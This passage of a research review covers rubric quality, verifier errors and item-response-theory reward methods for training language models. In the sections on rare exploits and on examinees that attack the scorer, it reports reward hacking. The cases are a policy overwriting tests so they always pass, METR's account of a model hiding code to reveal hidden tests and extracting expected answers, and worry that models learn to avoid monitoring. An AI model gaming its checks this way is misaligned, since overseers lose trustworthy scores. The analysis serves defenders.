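The experiment used 60 rubrics written by experts, some for professional documents, such as a paramedic's review of how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, and others for command-line programming tasks. For each of the first eight defects in the table, Qi and colleagues made a version of every rubric with about half the criteria damaged. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with about a quarter and about three quarters of the criteria damaged, bringing the total to 720 damaged rubrics. They tested weighting separately, on 105 more.

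A language model received the task, the whole rubric and instructions for creating the defect. To make a rubric hackable, for example, it replaced the real requirement with something easy to fake, such as a keyword or a minimum length. Deleting criteria and changing weights required no model.

Qi and colleagues then calculated 17 measurements for each rubric, including the average CVR, ratings of how relevant the criteria were to the task, a score for repetition and the number of criteria. They trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the planted defect from these measurements, and always tested it on tasks it had not seen in training. The classifier was correct 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for a strong language model asked directly to name the defect and 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight defects.

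A drop in the average content validity ratio (CVR) was the main sign of hackable, rigid and misaligned rubrics. Experts who consider advice on urgent help essential are unlikely to consider the word "urgent" essential. The average CVR also fell further as more criteria were damaged, by about 0.155 for each additional tenth in the case of hackability. The effect was larger for professional documents than for programming tasks. Rigid criteria, for example, lowered the average CVR by 0.87 for the documents and 0.42 for the programming tasks.

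Ungrounded criteria were the hardest to detect from any single measurement, and damaging more criteria made no clear difference. The classifier still found 78 per cent of the ungrounded ones by detecting a slight drop in relevance without a drop in CVR.

### Weights that contradict the panel

A rubric can contain the right criteria and give most of the points to the least important ones. Qi and colleagues checked for this in the 60 original rubrics by comparing the ranking of criteria by weight with their ranking by CVR. They could calculate the correlation for 48 rubrics. In the other 12, every criterion had the same CVR.

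The average correlation was 0.195, so the experts' weights agreed only weakly with the panel's judgments. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics, meaning that criteria the panel considered less essential tended to earn more points.

Chance may explain some of the ten negative correlations. The rubrics averaged about 15 criteria, which gives Spearman's rank correlation (the most common kind) a standard error of about 0.27. Judging by the published figures, the correlations varied between rubrics by about 0.30. If every rubric had the same weak positive relation between weight and importance, chance variation of that size would make about a quarter of the correlations negative, close to the observed 10 in 48. A low correlation is therefore a reason to recheck the weights, but it doesn't prove they are wrong.

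For the planted version, a program moved points from the criteria with a positive CVR to the others without changing their wording. The average correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the lowest level of damage. At the highest level, the essential criteria held only 8 per cent of the points, down from 72 per cent. Sixteen of the 17 original measurements did not change, because they don't use the weights. Detecting this defect was nearly guaranteed, because the program used the panel's ratings to choose which criteria would lose points, and the researchers then compared the new weights with the same ratings. The result confirms that the arithmetic works, but it doesn't show that the panel is right about which criteria matter.

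### Why merging criteria raises relevance

Average relevance seems a sensible measure of a rubric, but an author can raise it by merging criteria. Suppose experts rate the relevance of four criteria for the letter from 0 to 1, and each is worth 25 points:

| Criterion | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Names the diagnosis | 0.9 |
| Says when to seek urgent help | 0.9 |
| Gives the clinic's telephone number | 0.5 |
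| Uses short paragraphs | 0.3 |

The average rating is 0.65. Suppose the author then merges the criteria into two worth 50 points each, "names the diagnosis and uses short paragraphs" and "says when to seek urgent help and gives the clinic's telephone number". Each merged criterion contains something important, so the experts might rate both at 0.9, raising the average to 0.9.

The rubric is now worse. A letter that names the diagnosis and says when to seek help, but is written in long paragraphs and omits the telephone number, used to earn 50 points. It now fails both criteria and scores zero, so during training the policy would get no credit for improving from a blank page to this letter.

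In the experiment, merging criteria raised their weighted relevance by about 1.5 standard deviations, and merging more of them raised it further. The weights in this measurement are not the criteria's points. Qi and colleagues conclude that any system rewarded for average relevance will drift towards merged criteria. That would apply to a model trained to write rubrics. But their results show a significant rise only in weighted relevance, not in the plain average. They recommend reporting the number of criteria alongside the average.

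### What the planted defects leave open

The classifier always chose among eight defects, and every rubric it saw contained one of them, so the experiment didn't test whether it could recognise a sound rubric. A developer with a new rubric first needs to know whether it is sound, and has no undamaged version to compare it with. Some of the evidence doesn't require one. When Qi and colleagues compared hackable rubrics with undamaged ones from any task, the hackable rubric had the higher average CVR only 13 per cent of the time. They have no equally clear result for most other defects. Three of the eight defects change the number of criteria, which is little help to a developer who doesn't know how many there should be.

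The planted damage was also heavier and simpler than most real damage. In every version, at least about a quarter of the criteria had the same defect, whereas a real rubric may have one bad criterion in 15. If the effect is proportional, making one criterion in 15 hackable would lower the average CVR by about 0.10, the same as changing about four of the 75 votes that five experts cast. The developer would do better to look at each criterion's own CVR, because the hackable criterion's could fall from 1 to −0.6.

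For each task, a language model invented a panel of five experts, and GPT-5.5 rated the criteria in each role. The panel for the paramedic's review included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. Lawshe's ratio is useful because the experts judge independently, but five roles played by one model may miss the same problems, much as the four roles in Chen and colleagues' reading tests produced nearly the same results. The 12 rubrics in which every criterion had the same CVR may be another sign of this, although a short technical checklist could consist entirely of essential checks.

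The method is also partly circular. The instructions for a misaligned criterion told a model to grade something the task did not ask for, and the panel then judged whether the criterion was essential to the task, so a low CVR follows almost directly from the instructions.

Qi and colleagues tested one part of this problem by repeating the ratings for hackable, rigid and misaligned rubrics with two Claude models and a Gemini model. The average CVR fell by similar amounts, so the result does not depend on GPT-5.5 alone. But the new panel still consisted of language models, and the check left out the defects that were harder to detect. A trial in which human experts rate some of the same damaged rubrics would be much more informative.

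In the earlier version of the study, GPT-5.2 looked for natural defects in 50 rubrics that experts had labelled. Its F1 score for hackability was zero, yet hackability produced the largest effect when the researchers planted it. The two tests used different methods, and few of the 50 rubrics were hackable, but the contrast suggests that real loopholes are subtler than a criterion that rewards a keyword.

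Snorkel AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells training data, so it gains if customers accept a numerical measure of rubric quality, particularly one on which its own rubrics score well. That is a good reason for other groups to repeat the experiment.

### Splitting criteria in real rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the earlier list of eight defects to existing medical benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Five models looked for defects. Depending on the model, they flagged 11 to 30 per cent of criteria as bundling requirements and 2 to 42 per cent of rubrics as hackable. Average agreement on which criteria or rubrics had a particular defect was poor, with a kappa between 0.08 and 0.30. The models agreed much better on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa between 0.74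 and 0.88.

Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether bundling affects scores, by repairing criteria instead of damaging them. They split each bundled criterion into equal parts and asked the same judge to score the same answers again. Suppose a criterion is worth six points and mentions rest, fluids and paracetamol:

| Original wording | What the answer mentions | Original points | Points after splitting |
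|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | Fluids only | 6 | 2 |
| All of the three | Rest and fluids | 0 | 4 |

In conversations with an "at least one" criterion, splitting lowered the average score by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model that answered and the judge. In conversations with an "all of" criterion, it raised the average by 19 points. The researchers had predicted these opposite effects. If the judge had simply become stricter or more lenient, both kinds of score would have moved in the same direction.

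The effect on whole benchmarks was much smaller. Splitting every bundled criterion lowered the scores of six models on HealthBench Professional by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking. On a mental health benchmark, scores mostly rose slightly. More than half of its "at least one" criteria are penalties, and splitting a penalty reduces the deduction for an answer that makes only one of the listed mistakes.

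A stable ranking is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, which uses the reward to compare several attempts at the same task. With the original "all of" criterion, an answer that covers two of the three points scores no higher than one that covers none.

These results can't show which scoring is better, and Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that clinicians would have to decide. If any one piece of advice is enough for the patient, "at least one of" is the right rule, and splitting it into separate criteria rewards an answer for listing everything. Keeping criteria atomic is therefore safer when an answer should meet every requirement than when any one of several alternatives is enough.

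### Whether the judge applies the criterion

Repairing a rubric helps only if the judge responds to its wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this directly on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion and keeping the answer the same. A judge that applies the criterion should then reverse its verdict. Gemma and Llama, two families of openly available models, did so in only 16.8 and 32.2 per cent, respectively, of the pairs of original and reversed criteria. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them. Still, when judges agree with one another, they may all be reacting to the general quality of the answer rather than to the criterion.

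The opposite test changes a rubric's presentation but not its meaning. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares scores after reversing the order of the criteria or rewording them. Scores tended to shift more with methods that gave the judge the raw rubric than with methods that first converted it to a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. A good judge should pass both tests, changing its verdict only when the rubric's meaning changes.

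Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, provide software for grading with rubrics, along with several measurements of how reliable such grading is. It puts each criterion to the judge separately, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to influence the next. It calculates the score as

score = (points for criteria met − penalties) / total positive points,

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With the letter's weights of 50, 30 and 20 and a 30-point penalty for frightening language, a letter that meets every criterion but frightens the patient gets 0.7. A letter that meets only the 20-point criterion and incurs the penalty gets 0, since 20 − 30 is below zero.

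Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, used the software to grade reports by three AI research systems against 931 expert-written criteria. They agreed on 78.5 per cent of decisions, with a kappa of 0.53, and disagreed most often about critical analysis. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, but Gemini gave higher scores. OpenAI's system, for example, averaged 0.771 with Gemini and 0.620 with Claude. A training run with Gemini as the judge would therefore reward some answers that Claude would reject.

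Sample answers help AI judges a little, as they do human scorers. On university chemistry answers that people had graded, Gemini matched the human decision 78.0 per cent of the time without examples and 80.7 per cent with five. Of 819 decisions, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. On a set of artificial chatbot conversations, removing the examples slightly lowered the accuracy of two judges and raised that of a third. The choice of judge mattered far more. With the same settings, Gemini matched the reference label exactly 60 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51 per cent and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 19 per cent. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences may be noise.

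Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small model with these scores as the reward. Its average rubric score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 under the training judge. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of answers, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be chance. The model may have partly learned Gemini's preferences, but both the answers and the judge changed, so the test can't show which change made the gain smaller. The software relies on the rubric being sound, and Rao and Callison-Burch call checking this an open problem.

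Planting defects in the answers tests the rubric and the judge together. In *Mubric* (2026), one model writes a rubric and another writes a reference answer. The system then adds known faults to the answer and has the judge score both versions. For the letter, it might remove the advice about urgent help. If the score barely drops, a model revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the score now drops further. Realistic faults are easier to create in an answer than in a rubric, because models often make such mistakes when answering. However, the method only improves how the rubric handles faults that someone thought to plant. A larger drop is also not always better, since the system could keep a rubric that takes off 90 points for a missing telephone number.

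## Why a training task is not just a test item

Test developers and AI developers agree that a task can be too easy. A test item that every examinee answers correctly can't separate strong examinees from weak ones, and a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. But a training task also changes the model that attempts it, so some scoring mistakes do much more harm in training than on a test.

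### Why both fields want medium difficulty

Many training systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several rollouts on the same task. If r is the reward of one rollout, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the rollout's advantage is

A = (r − m) / s.

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rollouts pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

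1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The table compares this chance with the information from a test item in item response theory, which is proportional to p(1 − p), and with the speed of learning. The last two columns give percentages of the maximum.

| Pass rate | Groups with both passes and failures | Information from a test item | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 94% | 84% | 77% |
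| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 36% | 22% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 15% | 8% | 2% |

The speeds come from a formula in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) that assumes a perfect verifier and an unlimited number of rollouts. A developer can partly make up for a low pass rate by collecting more rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.02, a group of 32 rollouts contains both passes and failures 48 per cent of the time.

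Another weakness of hard tasks is that a rare pass has a large effect on training. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the advantage of a pass is √((1 − p) / p), where p is the pass rate. In a group of eight rollouts, each pass has an advantage of 1 if four pass, and 2.65 if only one does. At a pass rate of 0.02, 93 per cent of the groups that contain both passes and failures have exactly one pass. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that such an update is noisy because it depends on a single success. If the verifier accepted that rollout by mistake, the update reinforces the mistake as strongly as a group of eight allows. On an exam, the same mistake would add one mark to one examinee's score.

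### A rare exploit on a test and in training

Suppose the policy has to repair a program and can also edit the automated tests that check the repair. In 2 per cent of its rollouts it replaces the tests with ones that always pass. In the rest it tries to repair the program and succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

On a test, the policy's expected score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314, compared with 0.3 without the exploit. An evaluator would hardly notice the difference of 0.014.

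Training can turn the same exploit into the policy's main strategy. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, in which strategies with above-average rewards become more common. In a simple version of their model, each update multiplies a strategy's weight by exp(0.5 × its average reward), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The step size of 0.5 is chosen here for illustration. The exploit's average reward is 1 and an honest attempt's is 0.3, so each update multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by exp(0.35), or about 1.42.

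| Updates | Rollouts that use the exploit | Rollouts the verifier accepts | Rollouts that really repair the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| 4 | 8% | 35% | 28% |
| 8 | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| 12 | 58% | 70% | 13% |
| 16 | 85% | 89% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 97% | 1% |

By the twelfth update, more than half of all attempts use the exploit. A developer who watches only the reward would see a very successful run. Making the exploit rarer at the start doesn't help much, since one that starts at 0.2 per cent of attempts needs only 18 updates to pass half. A smaller step size delays this but doesn't prevent it.

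Wrongly rejecting good work has a milder effect in this model. Suppose instead that the policy uses an unusual but valid repair method in 2 per cent of rollouts, that the method also works 30 per cent of the time, and that the verifier always rejects it. After 12 updates the policy uses the method in about 0.3 per cent of rollouts, but it still repairs the program as often as before. A wrong rejection makes the behaviour rarer, so the verifier has fewer chances to repeat the error, whereas a wrong acceptance makes the behaviour more common.

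*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls it a silent false positive when a verifier accepts a wrong answer, and says this error is more directly connected with reward exploits than rejecting a correct answer is. The policy can find such a fault through repeated rewards, without seeing the verifier's code.

Wrongly accepting bad work can therefore do far more harm in training than in testing if the policy sometimes produces such work, the verifier reliably accepts it, and honest work receives less reward.

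### When the conclusion fails

If the policy never tries an exploit, training can't reinforce it. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The same is true of good strategies, so pass/fail rewards alone can't teach a policy to solve a task that is completely beyond it.

Random errors are also much less dangerous than the toy model suggests, because the policy can't learn to trigger them. Rad and colleagues measure a verifier's usefulness by

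J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

As long as J is above zero, their theory predicts that noise slows learning but does not change the final result. A verifier that makes each kind of error 20 per cent of the time has a J of 0.6. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested one kind of random error by reversing all the rewards in randomly chosen groups. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, the trained model's average score on new programming problems was within 1 percentage point of the score without noise, though the 95 per cent interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. This is because reversing a group's rewards reverses its advantages, so the average push is (1 − 2 × 0.2), or 60 per cent, of the normal one and still points the right way. Reversing the rewards of individual rollouts appeared to do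 more damage. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't represent a verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

Even when errors are random, wrong acceptances may do slightly more harm than wrong rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an experiment by Rad and colleagues in which J was 0.3 in both noisy conditions. The model scored 20.8 without noise, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

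The toy model's most questionable assumption is that honest attempts never become more reliable. In Mroueh's analysis, training reinforces each complete answer rather than each strategy, so every accepted answer to a question gains weight by the same factor. In the example, 0.314 of all rollouts are accepted and 0.02 are exploits, so exploits make up 6.4 per cent of accepted rollouts. That share would stay the same throughout training, and honest repairs would supply the rest.

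Which description is more accurate depends on what the policy can reuse. Overwriting a test file takes the same few steps in every coding task, so the policy can learn it as a habit and repeat it across tasks. A correct repair fits only one program, and a wrong answer that a single faulty task accepts is also specific to that task.

Two experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) fit this distinction. Both trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Each sum appeared only once, so including the word was the only trick that worked on all of them. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like program code followed by an arbitrary result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a correct verifier. When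 the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of sound working, and accuracy stopped at 64.3 per cent. This did less harm because "Certainly" could go with a correct answer, but once a model always earns the reward, the reward gives it no signal for improving.

By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied ordinary gaps in the tests of 250 Python problems. Some training runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used about 105 extra tests per problem. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs that Zhang examined were genuinely wrong. But on new problems the two sets of models finished only 0.20 points apart, and the share of wrong programs the tests accepted did not grow. The wrong programs were honest mistakes on particular problems, and correct programs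 earned the same reward, so Mroueh's version of the model fits better here. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, so it remains open whether larger models would learn to exploit the gaps.

Some results fit neither version. Egashira and colleagues tried many short phrases as triggers. Among phrases that tended to occur in wrong answers, the frequent ones ruined the training, but the rarer ones faded away, although the verifier always accepted answers containing them. The toy model predicts that the rarer ones would spread. Perhaps honest work improved too quickly. The extra reward from a trigger shrinks as honest attempts succeed more often, and under a correct verifier accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

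The overall error rate is a poor guide to how much a verifier's errors harm training. In another of their experiments, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Accepting only those on one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted wrong answers but made training worse. The one-sided reward probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Wrong rejections also harm training, particularly if a verifier rejects most of the good answers. Simple mathematics checkers often reject correct answers, like the GSM8K grader that rejected "$7.00", and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that this deprives the policy of useful feedback. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5 per cent were correct. Policies can sometimes adapt to such errors. When Egashira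 and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. But if the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject at all.

A developer who closes a loophole by adding stricter tests may also increase wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which language models wrote tests to replace weak ones, and 61.9 per cent of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference repair. Reliable exploits usually deserve the most attention, but the developer should count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections after every change.

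### Changing ability and repeated exposure

Exam developers can pretest an item once because the next group of candidates will probably resemble the last. A policy, however, changes throughout training. If its pass rate on a task rises from 0.3 to 0.98, the share of useful groups falls from 94 to 15 per cent. The task has served its purpose, but the original estimate of its difficulty no longer applies.

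The verifier's error rate can also change even if the verifier doesn't. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no reference answer that correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. It also rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter. Both findings come from outside reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a developer who checks a verifier only before training may miss errors it will make on the model's later answers.

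Repeated exposure is a security problem for exams, but a training run may show the policy the same task many times by design. When the shirt question has the wrong key of £48, each strong exam candidate loses one mark, but in training each repetition pushes the policy further towards £48, a mistake it already makes sometimes.

Exposure also makes it harder to see whether training worked. Gupta and Joshi report that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them. A Llama model could do so for 3.8 per cent. In another study they review, random rewards raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on that set by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the gain from random rewards largely vanished on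 a newer set of questions, so it was poor evidence of mathematical skill. A developer therefore needs questions that the model could not have seen before training.

### Examinees that attack the scorer

An examinee who notices that the longest option is usually correct still has to choose from the options on the paper, but an AI model with access to a computer may be able to inspect or change the scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

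METR usually reports a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
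| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting an attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes measures the ability to defeat the scoring as well as the ability to program. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that it did not change its conclusions because of this review.)

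In this evaluation, the exploits made the score hard to interpret. In training they would also influence the model, and counting detected exploits as failures might not be enough. Let d be the share of exploits that the developer detects, and h the success rate of honest attempts. Since an undetected exploit earns 1 and a detected one earns 0, the exploit's average reward is 1 − d. In the toy model it spreads whenever

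1 − d > h.

If the policy solves a task honestly 30 per cent of the time, the developer must detect more than 70 per cent of exploits to make them decline, and more than 98 per cent if the honest success rate is 2 per cent. The policy therefore learns little from very hard tasks, which also need nearly perfect security. Partial detection also favours the exploits that are hardest to detect. METR has a similar concern that later models might show fewer signs of misbehaviour because they have learned to avoid the monitoring.

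### What exams have learned from coaching, guessing and leaks

An exam becomes more like a training run if it is used for many years. Coaching courses search past papers for patterns in the answers and teach these to thousands of candidates. If only 2 per cent of candidates would notice a trick by themselves, a popular course could spread it to half of all candidates. The test developer then has much the same problem as the AI developer, though it builds up more slowly.

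Candidates also learn to use the clues that careless item writers leave. *Writing Multiple Choice Test Questions*, a tutorial with examples from software testing, describes how a writer can mislead these candidates by putting the same kinds of clues in distractors. An unsure candidate may choose a distractor because it repeats a phrase from the reading, or because it is the only option without a grammatical error.

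Some exams discourage guessing by deducting marks. If a question has k options and a wrong answer costs 1 / (k − 1) marks, a blind guess is worth nothing on average. With four options the penalty is a third of a mark, and 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0. The same reasoning applies to exploits. If c is the penalty for a detected exploit, exploiting stops being worthwhile in the toy model when

c > (1 − d − h) / d.

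If half of the exploits are detected and honest attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time, any penalty above 0.4 is enough. A penalty doesn't improve detection, though, so exploits that the developer never detects still spread.

Testing programmes handle leaks by keeping a large pool of items, limiting how often each appears, and replacing those that become known. A large and varied set of tasks should also help in training, because a solution memorised for one task won't solve another. Such a set protects less against an exploit that works on every task.

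A faulty training task also needs a different remedy from a faulty test item. An exam board that discovers a compromised item can drop it and rescore the papers. Deleting a faulty task from the training set doesn't undo the updates it has already caused in the model, so the developer has to return to an earlier saved copy or train out the habit the model learned from the task.

### Practice items as a closer model

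Educators also write questions to help students learn. *Writing Multiple Choice Test Questions* distinguishes questions that the writer can defend as fair from questions that help a student gain insight. It gives priority to fairness in high-stakes exams and to insight in questions meant to support learning. The tutorial also describes a certification exam whose public question bank serves as a study guide. Questions that would be too hard on an ordinary exam can be instructive there, especially if the bank includes discussions of the answers.

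Training tasks have the same purpose as practice questions, so developers should judge them in a similar way. Suppose an exercise on falling objects clears up a misunderstanding for every pupil who tries it, and they all answer it correctly afterwards. Its discrimination is then zero, even though it is an excellent exercise. To judge an exercise, a teacher has to check whether pupils who practised on it do better on other questions. Zhang's comparison does this for a whole set of tasks by measuring both groups of models on new problems with the stricter tests.

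A pass/fail reward also leaves out the explanations that practice exercises can give students. *Personalized Multimodal Feedback Using Multiple External Representations* (Revenga-Lozano, Avila and colleagues, 2026) followed 661 German physics students who had access to 43 online exercises. After each answer, students saw whether they were right and could open explanations in words, graphs or mathematics. Those who used the explanations did slightly better on a later test, after allowing for prior knowledge and confidence. The study was observational, and keen students may simply open more explanations. But the result agrees with earlier research reviewed in the paper, in which explanations generally helped more than only being told whether an answer was right.

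A policy usually receives only a score, without an explanation. A student who fails a very hard exercise can still learn from the explanation, but a policy that fails all eight attempts gets nothing to learn from, so the advice about hard practice questions doesn't apply to training with pass/fail rewards. A rubric shows the developer which criteria an answer missed, but the policy learns only from the total score unless the training method also uses the results for individual criteria.

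Teachers have little reason to protect the marking of a practice exercise, because students who copy the answers gain only a green tick. A policy, however, learns whatever the reward reinforces, so the verifier needs at least as much protection as the marking of a high-stakes exam, even when the task is only for practice.

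## Training runs that use item statistics

Grading eight rollouts against a rubric with 15 criteria produces 120 verdicts per task. GRPO needs one reward per rollout, so the developer must combine each rollout's 15 verdicts, usually by adding up the points for the criteria it met. Three research groups have replaced this sum with methods that account for how each criterion performs, much as test developers look at how each item performs. Another group checked its rubric against human judgements before training began.

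### Criteria that don't separate the rollouts

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how many rubric criteria distinguish one rollout from another in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. They sampled groups of rollouts on 1,300 prompts from two models that had not yet had rubric training. Depending on the model and dataset, every rollout in a group passed 17 to 26 per cent of the criteria, and no rollout passed another 20 to 33 per cent. A criterion of either kind adds the same amount to every reward in the group, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. About half of the criteria therefore gave the policy nothing to learn from. The points that experts assigned to the criteria were almost uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, so they didn't help identify the useful criteria.

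Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. If p is the share of rollouts that pass a criterion, POW3R calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts, √(p(1 − p)), and divides it by the average for criteria in the same category. It blends the result with 1, so that no criterion loses all its weight, and multiplies the expert's points by this factor. Training uses the new weights on its next pass through the tasks.

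*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) introduced DIVA, which weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts, p(1 − p), and leaves out the points. Suppose the policy writes eight letters that explain a diagnosis. The table shows how each method would weight the three criteria, with the weights scaled to add up to 100. The POW3R column assumes an even blend and ignores some smaller adjustments.

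| Criterion | Letters that pass | Expert's points | POW3R | DIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the diagnosis | 8 of 8 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Describes the treatment | 4 of 8 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Says when to seek urgent help | 1 of 8 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Reducing the weight of the diagnosis criterion has no effect by itself in this example. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so scaling up the other two criteria together would leave every advantage unchanged. The effect comes from the balance between those two. The treatment counts 1.5 times as much as urgent help under the expert's points, about twice as much under POW3R and 2.3 times as much under DIVA. If doctors consider the advice on urgent help essential, that is a change in the wrong direction. (In a rubric with several categories, POW3R gives each category an equal share of the reward, so moving weight within one category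 also changes how its criteria compare with those in others.)

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on each of two datasets, with three runs per setting. POW3R outperformed the simpler rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps to reach the same performance. The 30 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only six combinations of model and dataset. Cook and colleagues report that DIVA improved win rate by 11.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges which of two answers is better.

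Both methods use only a criterion's pass rate, which in exam terms is its difficulty, and don't check its discrimination. They can therefore favour a vague criterion that the judge accepts at random, as ARISE-RL's difficulty bonus can.

### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, try to use discrimination as well. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), came out of Microsoft and the University of British Columbia in September. It treats each rollout as an examinee and each criterion as an item. A rollout has an unknown quality z, and its chance of meeting a criterion is

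P = Φ(a(z − b)).

Here b is the criterion's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same S shape as the usual IRT curve.

An exam developer estimates a and b from the responses of hundreds of examinees, but a new rubric has no such data. Yazdani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict both values from the text of the prompt and the criterion. They fit this network to verdicts on earlier rollouts before policy training starts.

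During training, the judge marks the rollouts in the usual way, and RRT then looks for the quality that best explains each rollout's whole pattern of passes and failures. It assumes beforehand that quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is the z that maximises

Σ log P (criteria met) + Σ log(1 − P) (criteria not met) − z² / 2.

This estimate becomes the reward. A criterion that was hard at first may become easy as the policy improves, so RRT also adjusts the network slightly after each policy update to fit the latest verdicts.

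To see how equal points can lead to different rewards, take two criteria worth 50 points each, with a discrimination of 1. "Names the diagnosis" has a difficulty of 0, so a letter of average quality passes half the time. "Says when to seek urgent help" has a difficulty of 2, and an average letter passes only about 2 per cent of the time. Solving the formula for the four possible letters gives these rewards:

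| The letter includes | Points | RRT reward | Advantage from points | Advantage from RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.52 | −1.41 | −1.47 |
| Diagnosis only | 50 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Urgent help only | 50 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both | 100 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

The second and third letters have equal points, so training on points rewards them equally. RRT ranks the third higher because meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality. This result requires the normal curve. With the usual logistic curve and equal discriminations, rollouts that meet the same number of criteria always get the same reward, whichever criteria they meet.

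However, the judge's mistakes on hard criteria distort the reward more. Suppose urgent help had a difficulty of 4, the highest the network can predict, and the judge wrongly passed a letter that contained neither point. The letter's reward would rise from −0.51 to 1.28, while a letter that named the diagnosis would get 0.51. Under the points system, the two letters would tie.

Yazdani and colleagues tested the effect of judging errors by reversing some verdicts and comparing the resulting rewards with those from the original verdicts. They used a version of RRT that estimates a and b from each rubric's own rollouts. When the errors were concentrated on particular criteria, this version stayed closer to the original rewards than counting the criteria met did. When the judge was lenient towards long answers, this version did worse than counting in all 19 settings.

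### Judging only the most informative criteria

Judging takes longer than any other stage of training in these experiments, so RRT can also reduce the number of criteria judged. The idea comes from computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question according to how the examinee has done so far. For each criterion not yet judged, RRT calculates the information it would give about a rollout,

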